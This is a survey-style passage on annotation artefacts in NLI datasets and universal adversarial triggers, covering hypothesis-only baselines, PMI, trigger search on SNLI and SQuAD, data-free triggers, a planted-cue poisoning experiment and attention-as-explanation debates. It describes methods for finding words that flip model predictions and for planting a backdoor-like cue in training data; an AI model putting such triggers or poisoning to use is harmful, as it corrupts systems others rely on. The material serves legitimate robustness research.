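### How much the hypothesis gives away

A hypothesis-only model is a classifier trained and tested on hypotheses without their premises. If hypotheses carried no information about the label, it could do no better than the majority baseline, which is the score from always choosing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier based only on which words and pairs of adjacent words occur. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, with baselines of about 35%. A version of Decomposable Attention without the premise did about as well.

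Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a recurrent network that reads the hypothesis in both directions. They grouped the datasets by origin as elicited, judged or recast. SNLI and MultiNLI are the two elicited datasets. In the judged datasets, people only chose the labels, and the hypotheses came from elsewhere, often from automatic rules. Researchers made the recast datasets by automatically converting data from other language tasks into sentence pairs. The MultiNLI scores below are for the development sets, and the rest are for test sets.

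| Dataset | Origin | Number of labels | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Majority baseline (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | elicited | 3 | 69.00 | 34.28 |
| MultiNLI, matched | elicited | 3 | 55.52 | 35.45 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | elicited | 3 | 55.18 | 35.22 |
| SciTail | judged | 2 | 66.56 | 60.04 |
| JOCI | judged | 3 | 62.61 | 57.26 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 2 | 85.27 | 85.27 |
| SICK | judged | 3 | 56.87 | 56.87 |
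| MPE | judged | 3 | 42.40 | 42.40 |
| SPR | recast | 2 | 86.57 | 65.44 |
| FN+ | recast | 2 | 61.11 | 57.48 |
| DPR | recast | 2 | 49.95 | 49.95 |

The model beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets, but doubled the baseline's score only on SNLI. On three of the five judged datasets, it chose the most common label every time. This is roughly what the data view predicts, since artefacts should be largest where someone wrote a sentence to fit a label.

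SPR is the main exception, with a gain of 21 points even though its hypotheses were generated from templates such as "X was sentient" rather than written to order. A model can guess that experts are sentient and a campaign is not, and Poliak and colleagues treat this kind of world knowledge as a different bias from a writing habit. On FN+ the cue seems to be grammar. Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that the model had correctly labeled entailed and found 88% of them grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labeled not entailed. A high hypothesis-only score therefore shows that hypotheses carry information about labels, but not what that information is or how a model behaves once it also has the premise.

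For SNLI, most of the information is in individual words. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) gave a classifier only a list of single words that tend to go with one label, and it reached 60.2% accuracy. Patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed between them, raised this to 64.4%. FastText scored 67.2% in the same comparison, so single words account for about four-fifths of its gain over the baseline.

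### Measuring the link between a word and a label

The simplest measure is the share of hypotheses containing a word that have a given label. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares that share with how common the label is overall. For a word $w$ and a label $c$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}=\log_2\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c)}.$$

If 96% of hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions and a third of all hypotheses are, the PMI between "nobody" and contradiction is $\log_2(0.96/0.333)$, or about 1.5 bits. A PMI of zero would mean that the word doesn't change the probability of the label. With three equally common labels, the highest possible value is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, so "nobody" is close to the maximum. If the other 4% of its hypotheses are split evenly between the remaining labels, its PMI with entailment is $\log_2(0.02/0.333)$, or about −4.1 bits. PMI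 has no lower limit, and a word that never occurs with a label has a PMI of minus infinity with that label.

The real share is probably higher than 96%. Liu and colleagues found that 99.7% of the SNLI training hypotheses containing "Nobody" are contradictions, and Poliak and colleagues found 52 out of 52 in a smaller set. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) reports 93% for about a quarter of the training data. The differences hardly matter here, since even 93% gives a PMI of 1.48 bits.

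PMI is less reliable for rare words. A word that occurs three times, each time in a contradiction, gets the maximum PMI of 1.58 bits, but one in 27 words that occur three times would do so by chance. A large vocabulary has many rare words, and those with a high PMI by chance would push "nobody" down the ranking. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the count of every word with every label before computing PMI (add-100 smoothing). The table shows this calculation for three invented words, assuming that the labels are equally common and that each word's other occurrences are split evenly between the other two labels.

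| Hypotheses with the word | Of these, contradictions | PMI without smoothing (bits) | PMI with add-100 smoothing (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 480 | 1.53 | 1.12 |
| 5,000 | 4,200 | 1.33 | 1.28 |

Smoothing reduces the rarest word's score almost to zero, because the 300 occurrences it adds far outnumber the 3 real ones. It also moves the most frequent word to the top, although a smaller share of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions. A high smoothed PMI therefore means that a word is both a strong sign of its label and reasonably frequent.

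Even the strongest words aren't very common. In Proebsting and Poliak's sample, "Nobody" appears 592 times in about 134,000 hypotheses, or fewer than one in 200. It can't contribute much to a hypothesis-only score of 67%, which must come from many different words. Being rare doesn't make it a weaker trigger, because the attacker adds it to every input.

### The match between triggers and artefacts

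An artefact in the data matters only if models that read both sentences rely on it. To look for signs of this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples into "easy" ones, whose labels fastText had guessed correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, whose labels it had not. On SNLI, ESIM scored 92.6% on easy examples and 71.3% on hard ones, while Decomposable Attention scored 92.4% and 69.4%.

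Liu and colleagues used a stricter division. They counted an example as hard if every artefact in it points to the wrong label, and as easy if every artefact points to the right one. Pretraining narrowed the gap in performance between the easy and hard examples, but the gap remained large.

| Model trained on SNLI | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decomposable Attention | 97.8 | 62.1 | 35.7 |
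| ESIM | 97.7 | 68.2 | 29.5 |
| BERT | 98.2 | 71.2 | 27.0 |
| RoBERTa | 98.9 | 75.8 | 23.1 |

These are ordinary, unaltered sentences, so garbled text can't explain the gap. But hard examples may also be hard for other reasons. One of them has a premise about a bare-chested man and a hypothesis about a gentleman with "no chest hair". The gold label is entailment, while "no" suggests contradiction. The label is doubtful, because a shirtless man may well have a hairy chest, so a model that gets this example wrong may not have been misled by "no".

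Triggers provide more direct evidence because the attacker changes one word and leaves the rest alone. Wallace and colleagues ranked every hypothesis word in SNLI by its smoothed PMI with each label, then looked up the ranks of ten triggers for each target label.

| Target label | Triggers in the top 5% by PMI | Lowest-ranked triggers (percentile) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| contradiction | 10 of 10 | none (97.11), zombies (98.53) |
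| neutral | 8 of 10 | adoptive (27.23), underpaid (75.24) |
| entailment | 5 of 10 | conspicuous (22.10), environments (30.84) |

"Nobody" has the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the dataset, and "winning" ranks at or very near the top for neutral. But the percentiles make the match look a little stronger than it is. After smoothing, most words probably have a PMI close to zero, so a slight association with a label is enough to put a word in the top few per cent. For example, "not" is in the 95th percentile for entailment, though few people would call it a sign of entailment.

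The exceptions may still come from the data. "Adoptive" has a low PMI with neutral, but "siblings" and "brothers" are both above the 99th percentile. All the models used in the search had GloVe vectors, which place words with similar uses close together. A model that had learned to link family words with neutral might therefore apply the link to a family word rarely seen in training. This is a guess that Wallace and colleagues didn't test.

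Words chosen only for their high PMI can also work as triggers. Wallace and colleagues took three of the words with the highest PMI for contradiction and added each one to entailed hypotheses. Decomposable Attention's accuracy on those pairs fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 3.77% with "naked" and 1.45% with "tv". Finding these triggers takes only word counts from SNLI, with no model or gradients.

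The trigger word "tv" is the strongest piece of evidence for the data view. It is associated with contradiction in SNLI because many captions describe people who are out and about, and an easy way to write something false about them is to say they are on a couch watching television. A model might react to "no" because negation often makes a sentence false in any kind of text, but a general tendency to trust negation too much would not explain why "tv" works, since nothing about its meaning makes a sentence false.

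The data view can also explain why Wallace and colleagues largely failed to find words that produce entailment. The single words most typical of entailment are weaker signals. According to Liu and colleagues, 78.8% of hypotheses with "outdoors" are entailed, while 99.7% of those with "Nobody" are contradictions. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a hypothesis-only model, whose average confidence was 0.84 for contradiction, 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment. Some words strongly associated with entailment still failed as triggers, including "least", which is in the 99.99th percentile. Word overlap between the two sentences explains these failures better, and that overlap is itself an artefact of workers shortening captions.

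The word counts in the training data explain which words are triggers and which label each one produces, but not the size of the effect. About 88% of hypotheses with "tv" are contradictions. Yet adding the word made the model mislabel more than 98% of entailed pairs, although the rest of each hypothesis still followed from its premise. The counts don't show whether a model that had learned correctly from the data would be affected this much by a single word.

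Simple counts also do much worse on SQuAD. Wallace and colleagues built triggers from words that often appear near the answers to each type of question, and kept the best of 20 random combinations. For "who" questions, this trigger succeeded on BiDAF 25.5% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the gradient search trigger. The "why" trigger never succeeded, even though it contained "because", the word most strongly linked to the text just before such answers. If the dataset explains the SQuAD triggers too, the relevant patterns must be more complicated than single words near an answer.

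### Triggers from the model alone

Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using SNLI's development examples, which came from the same writing task as the training set, so the search itself could have produced part of the match by favouring words that suit SNLI. The data-free method in *MINIMAL* removes this possibility.

The method needs only the trained model. It first builds artificial inputs for each label, called class impressions, by searching for text that the model treats as typical of that label. It then searches for triggers using these inputs instead of real examples. The earlier SNLI attack needed about 3,000 real examples per label.

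A single word found without any data lowered accuracy on SNLI's entailed pairs from 90.95% to less than 0.6%, about as much as the best words found by searching on real examples. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the trigger this method found cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%.

These results mean that an attacker can find a trigger using only the model's parameters, so a company that publishes a model can't prevent this attack by keeping its training data private. They also mean that the weakness was in the model before the search began and didn't come from the search examples. They don't show whether it came from the training data or from the way the model learned from that data, because both shape the parameters.

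### Hypotheses that language models write

If the writing task causes the artefacts, they should appear no matter who writes the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak tested this by giving language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b each wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. The researchers checked 300 pairs from each model's set by hand and dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

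They then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers, Naive Bayes and BERT, on each set. Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from individual words.

| Writer of the hypotheses | Labels the researchers agreed with (%) | Naive Bayes, hypothesis only (%) | BERT, hypothesis only (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 92.7 | 64 | 72 |
| Mistral 7b | 83.7 | 80 | 86 |
| Llama-2 70b | 89.7 | 85 | 91 |
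| GPT-4 | 94.3 | 92 | 96 |

The language models left far stronger artefacts than people did. GPT-4's labels were the most accurate, but its hypotheses were also the most predictable, so checking labels by hand would not have revealed the problem. More than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions, over a fifth, contain the phrase "swimming in a pool".

Many of the telltale words came from the example in the instructions. "Sitting" and "couch" indicate contradiction in Mistral's hypotheses, and "Someone" and "catch" indicate neutral in Llama's. This fits the suggestion that the same example primed SNLI's human writers, though language models are known to copy from their prompts and people may do so less.

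The models also used some of the same tricks as the crowd workers. A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on SNLI's. The task may lead any writer to use these tricks, or GPT-4 may have been trained on SNLI. GPT-4's hypotheses share few words with SNLI's for the same premise and label, which is evidence against word-for-word copying but doesn't rule out imitation of the style.

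In a longer follow-up, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) limited a Naive Bayes classifier to the ten most informative words in each set. The classifier still scored above 60% on all three machine-written sets, but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. The artefacts in the machine-written sets are therefore concentrated in a handful of words, rather than spread over many as in SNLI.

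The data view can be tested on a full NLI model trained on GPT-4's pairs. GPT-4's ten most frequent telltale words for contradiction start with "swimming" and "pool", and don't include "nobody", "no" or "not". If triggers come from the data, the model should be highly vulnerable to "swimming" and less so to "nobody". If "nobody" were just as powerful, the dataset could not be the whole explanation. Proebsting and Poliak trained only classifiers that see the hypothesis without the premise, so their experiments don't settle the question.

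Artefacts may not be inevitable, but the evidence from *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, is limited. *SEA-NLI* reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, while the same models scored between 77% and 88% with the premise. (F1 combines the share of a model's answers for a label that are correct with the share of that label's examples it finds.) FastText and the other classifiers above learned SNLI's artefacts by training on its labelled hypotheses, whereas the *SEA-NLI* scores come from two general-purpose 27-billion-parameter models, apparently without such training. A model without that training can't learn the dataset's artefacts, and if it answered "neutral" whenever the premise was missing, its average F1 over three equally common labels would be about 17%. A much stricter test would be to train a classifier on *SEA-NLI*'s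 own hypotheses first.

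## The view that models give single words too much weight

Word counts don't explain why one word can outweigh everything else in a pair of sentences. According to the learner view, neural networks learn in a way that makes them rely on cues in the data more than the data warrants. Some triggers that match no known artefact, such as "adoptive", also support this view. The odd words from the entailment search, such as "conspicuous", are weaker evidence because triggers for that label largely failed.

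A rough calculation can estimate how much a single word should shift a model's prediction. About 88% of SNLI hypotheses containing "tv" are contradictions. If the rest split evenly between the other two labels, the word favours contradiction over entailment by about 15 to 1. Among the pairs that Decomposable Attention labels as entailment without a trigger, truly entailed pairs outnumber true contradictions by about 17 to 1, judging by the error rates that Wallace and colleagues report. When the two ratios are combined, entailment remains slightly more likely than contradiction for an average pair and much more likely for a clear one, yet the model labelled only 1.45% of entailed pairs correctly after "tv" was added. Of the hypotheses containing "nobody", 99.7% are contradictions, so the ratio is over 600 to 1, enough to justify switching to contradiction on all but the clearest pairs.

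This assumes that the word and the rest of the pair are independent evidence, which is doubtful because "tv" probably often appears in SNLI with words like "watching" and "couch". Even so, "tv" looks like a better example of over-attention than "nobody".

### What the SQuAD triggers exploit

The SQuAD triggers seem to favour the learner view, because simple word counts explain them poorly. To look for artefacts, Wallace and colleagues took the four words on either side of each correct answer and computed their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the question type. Some trigger words had the highest possible score, including "who" after the answers to "who" questions. But others never occur in those positions, such as "how" in the "who" trigger and "evergreen" in the "when" trigger.

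In a separate test, they shuffled the words surrounding the false answer in the triggers from the two-model search. The table shows how often BiDAF gave the false answer, and includes the triggers built from high-PMI words for comparison.

| Question type | False answer alone (%) | With high-PMI words (%) | With searched words (%) | Searched words shuffled, average (%) | Best of ten shuffles (%) |
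| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 34.4 | 27.8 | 30.7 |
| when | 28.6 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 21.2 | 38.0 |
| where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 42.9 | 34.8 | 40.8 |

High-PMI words clearly improved on the bare answer only for "who" questions. The effect of word order varied by question type. Shuffling the words made the "why" trigger almost useless, perhaps because it moved "because" away from the false answer. The "who" and "where" triggers kept about four-fifths of their success on average. For "when" questions, the average shuffle did worse than a bare date, so badly placed words can be worse than none. For every question type except "why", the best shuffle came within four points of the original, so several orders work.

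Wallace and colleagues also cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". The triggers then made BiDAF choose the false answer over every other name, date or place in the paragraph for 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. They also succeeded on 96.0% of "why" questions. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the model relies too heavily on finding text that fits the question type, and on the words next to that text.

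I would read the 100% with some care, though.

The question "who?" has no right answer, so returning the trigger's name isn't an error. With full questions the success rate was below 50%, so the other words of the question protected the model more often than not. Models may also learn type matching from the data. Sugawara and colleagues found in 2018 that models often keep the same answer when only the question word remains, so matching the type must often be enough to answer SQuAD questions correctly. The SQuAD triggers are therefore good evidence that models rely on shallow patterns, though these patterns involve more than single words. They are weaker evidence that this reliance comes from the learner rather than the dataset.

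### Why contradiction resists

The SNLI models were harder to push away from contradiction than towards it. If they simply overreacted to words, both directions should be equally easy. Researchers have proposed two causes for the difference.

Wallace and colleagues point to word overlap, a suspected sign of entailment that a fixed trigger cannot increase. Verma and Agarwal point instead to words typical of one label. Contradictory hypotheses often already contain words typical of contradiction, such as "sleeping", and one added word has to outweigh them all. They counted the five words most typical of each label and found 312 occurrences for contradiction, 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment.

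An invented example shows how both causes could work. Suppose each cue adds points to one label and the model picks the label with the most points. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field". High word overlap adds 3 points to entailment, "joyously" adds 4 to neutral, and "nobody" adds 6 to contradiction.

| Hypothesis | Points before the trigger (entailment / neutral / contradiction) | Label with "joyously" | Label with "nobody" |
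| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two dogs are running. | 3 / 0 / 0 | neutral | contradiction |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | 1 / 3 / 0 | neutral | contradiction |
| The dogs are crossing a river. | 0 / 0 / 2 | neutral | contradiction |
| The pets are sleeping on a couch. | 0 / 0 / 7 | contradiction | contradiction |

Adding "joyously" doesn't change the prediction for the last hypothesis because "sleeping" and "couch" give contradiction 7 points. The river sentence is also a contradiction, but it has no giveaway word, so the trigger changes its prediction. No word in the example produces entailment. If "outdoors" adds only 1 point to entailment, it can't change any of the last three predictions. Real models don't add up fixed points, as the effects of word position show, but the example illustrates the logic of the two proposals.

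Overlap explains why no word could force entailment, but not why words that push towards neutral work on entailed pairs and mostly fail on contradictory ones. "Championship" made Decomposable Attention label 98% of entailed pairs neutral, whereas the five most effective words against contradictory pairs produced a neutral label on only 29% to 36% of them. Giveaway words could account for that difference, but Verma and Agarwal inferred this cause from their counts and didn't test it separately. They also counted only five words, which isn't enough to show that most contradictions contain a giveaway word.

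A test could separate the two causes by dividing contradictory pairs into those with giveaway words and those without, then adding a neutral trigger to both groups. If giveaway words keep the prediction from flipping, it should flip far more often for the pairs without them. A second test would raise the overlap by appending words copied from each pair's premise. If models treat overlap as a sign of entailment, this should produce the entailment errors that no fixed word could. Both causes may be real.

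### How to measure a word's influence

The most direct way to measure a word's influence is to remove it and see how much the output changes, a method called deletion or leave-one-out. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) measured this change as half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities. If "nobody" changes the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction from 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, the absolute changes are 0.89, 0.06 and 0.95, so the word's influence is 0.95 out of a possible 1. A trigger attack reverses this test by adding a word to a hypothesis and comparing the outputs with and without it.

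Gradient attribution instead measures how steeply the output changes as the numbers in a word's vector change. It doesn't require deleting words, but a plain gradient can miss a word that has already had its full effect. For example, suppose the output rises with $x$ until $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, even though the output would drop if $x$ fell to zero.

Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the slope along the whole path from a baseline to the actual input:

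$$(x-x_{0})\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big(x_{0}+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x_{0})\Big).$$

Here $x_0$ is the baseline, often a vector of zeros, and $m$ is the number of steps. In the example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output rose.

### The dispute over attention weights

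Attention weights would be a convenient substitute, because the model computes them anyway. Jain and Wallace (Byron Wallace, not Eric Wallace of the trigger paper) tested whether attention weights identify the words responsible for a prediction. They trained recurrent networks with attention on several tasks and compared the ranking of words by attention with the rankings by gradient and by deletion. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On SNLI, the average τ between attention and gradient rankings was 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the label, and between attention and deletion rankings it was 0.43 to 0.44.

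The SNLI result is weaker evidence against attention than it looks. Deletion agreed considerably better with gradients than with attention on most datasets, but not on SNLI. The attention weights also covered only the premise, so they give no information about a trigger in the hypothesis.

In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and replaced its attention weights. One network had judged a film review negative with most of its attention on "waste". They found other weights that concentrated on "was" and left the output unchanged at 0.01. They argued that the two words can't both be mainly responsible, and that a picture of the weights is therefore a misleading explanation.

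Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the rankings but not this second argument. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights swapped in for a single review do not come from any trained model. They therefore trained complete models to copy the original predictions while using different attention. They found such models, but the attention weights usually could not differ from the originals as much as the swapped-in weights did without changing the predictions.

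Wiegreffe and Pinter also built a simple network that processed each word separately from its neighbours and used attention weights supplied from outside the network. On IMDb film reviews, its F1 was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights therefore carry information about which words matter. They conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, meaning one that reflects how the model reached its prediction. They didn't test NLI.

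Showing that a model gives a single word too much weight requires a faithful explanation, one that reflects how the model reached its prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends gradient and deletion methods, which researchers designed for this purpose, over attention weights. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considers the wider dispute over attention weights unlikely to end soon, but trigger research can rely on deletion methods in the meantime.

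One small study, *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (Subhash, Bialas and colleagues, 2023), did look at attention to trigger words. The researchers found a five-word trigger that cut DistilBERT's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%. They expected the model to pay disproportionate attention to the trigger but found no conclusive evidence that it did. In OPT-350M, which generates text, the last word of another trigger attended strongly to itself. In their main analysis, they compared GPT-2's internal vectors rather than its attention, and found that the trigger's vectors lay close to those of the offensive text it was meant to produce. The researchers report no numerical measure of attention, tested altered versions of only one trigger, and warn that compressing the vectors for comparison may give an incomplete picture. Still, the DistilBERT result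 suggests that a word can strongly influence a model without receiving an obviously large attention weight.

### Why networks prefer simple cues

If the learner is at fault, something in training must favour single words over comparing two sentences. The main candidate is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn the simplest pattern that predicts the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data in which they could control how simple each pattern was.

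Each of Shah and colleagues' examples was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to predict which of two classes the example belonged to. For the first number, one cut separated the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. Shah and colleagues define simplicity by this count, the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible.

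To see which numbers a trained network used, the researchers replaced some of them with values from other examples, which broke their link with the label. When they replaced the simple number, the network's score for ranking the two classes fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.5, no better than guessing. Replacing all 49 complex numbers had no effect. The result held for three kinds of network, and a wide network still ignored the complex numbers when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the patterns in the complex numbers, since they reached 100% accuracy once the simple number was removed.

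All the patterns these networks saw predicted the label perfectly, so the data didn't favor any of them. In another experiment, the data favored the complex patterns. Shah and colleagues made the simple number only 95% predictive and left the others, now with seven bands each, at 100%. The networks still relied on the simple number alone and scored about 95% on new examples, even after a search over training settings. This is the clearest demonstration of the learner view's claim that a network relies on a cue more than its data warrants.

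Simplicity bias is another possible explanation of transfer. When Shah and colleagues looked for one fixed change that would fool a network on any input, over 99% of the change was to the simplest feature, and networks of different designs had nearly the same weakness. Triggers may therefore transfer between SNLI models partly because the same patterns are simple for different models, not only because the models share a dataset.

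Extending the finding from lists of numbers to language relies on an analogy. The presence of "nobody" is plausibly a simpler pattern than a relation between two sentences, but no one has counted the straight pieces in either. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work used partly artificial data because "feature" had no general definition. They define it rigorously, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. SNLI models also score well above hypothesis-only models, so they must use the premise to some extent and can't be as extreme as the networks of Shah and colleagues.

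Better data may not remove simplicity bias. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even when the data is balanced and contains no obvious shortcut, because some groups of examples are more complex for a model than others.

For language, the closest evidence is in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021). They ranked words by local mutual information, which multiplies PMI by how often the word and label occur together and so favours frequent words. They then used integrated gradients to find the words that most influenced a BERT model on each MultiNLI training example. The most influential word ranked in the top 5% for 25.3% of examples, and at least one of the three most influential words did for 66.0%.

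Du and colleagues take this as a strong preference for frequent words tied to a label, but they don't report the rate expected by chance. Their top 5% includes stop words and punctuation, which make up much of any text. If these tokens made up 30% of each example, three tokens picked at random would include at least one of them about 66% of the time. These figures alone are weak evidence of a preference.

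Another measurement by Du and colleagues is more telling, because the most influential word was in the hypothesis for 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral pairs, although premises are usually longer. The method is limited here too, because they applied it only to the final part of the network, by which point BERT has already mixed information from the premise into the vectors for the hypothesis.

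Du and colleagues also examined the order in which a model learns. They split the training examples into a half with strong shortcuts and a half without, and trained the model on the shortcut half first. Its accuracy on validation data rose quickly, then fell when it trained on the harder half. They infer that in ordinary training, too, a model learns the shortcuts first and harder patterns later.

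Finally, they planted a cue of their own by putting a double quotation mark in front of the hypothesis in a tenth of MultiNLI's entailed training examples, about 3% of the training set. They trained DistilBERT on the result, and when they put the mark on every test example, the model answered "entailment" every time. A fixed symbol can therefore make a model label contradictory pairs as entailment if the training data ties the symbol closely enough to that label. SNLI seems to have no word tied that closely to entailment. Giveaway words may still protect contradictory pairs, because the experiment used only test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and the contradictions among them probably contain few such words.

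The planted mark was an almost perfect sign of entailment in training, so following it doesn't by itself prove that the model gave it more weight than the data justified. But Du and colleagues also trained a model on the same examples with a method that discourages confident predictions where shortcuts are strong. That model labelled 30.45% of the marked contradictions and 17.53% of the marked neutral pairs correctly, up from zero. It still failed on most of these pairs, but the improvement came from the training method, since the examples were the same.

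## The view that triggers show less than is claimed

The data view and the learner view both assume that a model makes a mistake when a trigger changes the label it predicts. Sceptics doubt this because the trigger may also have changed the correct label, or left the sentence without one. They also object that the hypothesis-only scores behind the data view come from models given no premise, so the scores can't establish that a model given both sentences ignores the premise.

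### Does the right label survive?

A reader can make sense of "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside" in two ways. Dropping the first word leaves the hypothesis entailed, while reading the sentence as a denial that anyone bought anything makes "contradiction" the correct label. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, favour the second reading, arguing that NLI triggers change the meaning of the sentence and that the models' predictions are therefore still right. If every reader agreed, Decomposable Attention's accuracy with "nobody" added would be over 99%, rather than the 0.15% that Wallace and colleagues reported without asking any readers how they understood the sentences.

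Trigger words that aren't negations can also change the correct label. A hypothesis is entailed only if everything in it follows from the premise, so almost any new detail makes an entailed hypothesis neutral. "Sad" was one of the words that led the model to call entailed pairs neutral. A reader who takes "sad a woman makes a purchase" to be about a sad woman would also choose neutral, because the premise doesn't mention her mood.

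The model's errors are harder to excuse with other triggers. "Championship" neither describes the woman nor negates the purchase, but it worked about as well as "nobody". Wallace and colleagues compared ten contradiction triggers with SNLI's word counts. Four are negations, two are forms of "sleep", and the other four, "cats", "alien", "aliens" and "zombies", negate nothing. In an example from Verma and Agarwal, the premise is "A youth is kicking a soccer ball in an empty brick area" and the neutral hypothesis is "a funny human kicking". Adding "cats" to the front of the hypothesis changed ELECTRA's label to contradiction. The premise leaves open whether there are cats nearby, so neutral is still the best label. Triggers raised the share of neutral pairs that ELECTRA labelled as contradictions from 5.97% to 73.61%.

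The sceptic's case is weakest for contradictory pairs. If a premise rules out that the dogs are asleep, it also rules out that the dogs are asleep and someone is joyful. Adding words therefore doesn't change the correct label as long as the original claim still stands, so a drop in accuracy on these pairs reflects real errors. Single words had a limited effect on these pairs, but Song and colleagues used the same gradient search to find longer triggers. The five words "mammals tall beings interact near" cut ESIM's accuracy on contradictory pairs from 79.83% to 13.44%. This is better evidence of error than the more famous result for "nobody".

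A similar guarantee is possible for entailed pairs if the added text is always true. *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks* comes close to this with the tautology "and false is not true", which made ELECTRA fail on nearly all entailed pairs. With the same ending, the model still labelled 73% of neutral pairs and 93% of contradictions correctly. However, the clause contains both "false" and "not", and the experiment didn't compare it with a harmless clause such as "and water is wet", so it can't show whether those two words caused the failures or whether any odd ending would have.

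### Unfamiliar text and random words

Inserting a word makes a sentence unlike anything in the training data, even if the word doesn't change the meaning. A changed prediction may therefore be a reaction to unfamiliar input rather than a sign that the model relies on that word. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) raises the same problem for deleted text. If a model predicts the same label for a hypothesis after its premise is removed, it may be ignoring premises, or it may be responding oddly to a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

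Two kinds of test with random words can help settle this. The first adds typical random words to measure the harm done by any stray word. In Verma and Agarwal's experiment, that harm was far smaller than the harm from triggers. The second tries many random words and keeps the most harmful, which measures how much the gradient search contributes. Song and colleagues did this with 256 random word sequences. The table gives their results for five-word triggers on ESIM and on a recurrent network trained on film reviews.

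| Examples attacked | No trigger (%) | Gradient search (%) | Worst of 256 random sequences (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI, entailment | 89.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.52 | 0.00 | 3.45 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 79.83 | 13.44 | 53.35 |
| Film reviews, positive | 89.00 | 10.67 | 47.19 |
| Film reviews, negative | 82.57 | 5.26 | 23.90 |

The search was unnecessary on entailed pairs. Arockiaraj and colleagues found something similar with single words. When they sampled words at random and kept the most damaging, "sisters" cut accuracy on entailed pairs from 91% to 0.6%. Even "spaghetti", which they picked by hand, cut accuracy to about 20%.

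These results make the near-zero scores on entailed pairs weaker evidence that models rely on single words. A model could score that low because it overreacts to particular words, or because it reasonably treats an unexplained addition as something the premise doesn't confirm. In the second case, though, it would answer "neutral", and "nobody" produced contradictions. The sceptic can explain that only by reading "nobody" as a denial, and "cats" can't be read that way. The other rows of the table also count against the sceptic, because a trigger found by search lowered scores on contradictory pairs and film reviews far more than the worst of 256 random ones did.

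### A search that tries to keep the meaning

Atanasova and colleagues took the sceptic's worry into account in their search for triggers. They attacked a fact-checking model, a version of RoBERTa trained on the FEVER dataset to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. These labels correspond closely to entailment, contradiction and neutral.

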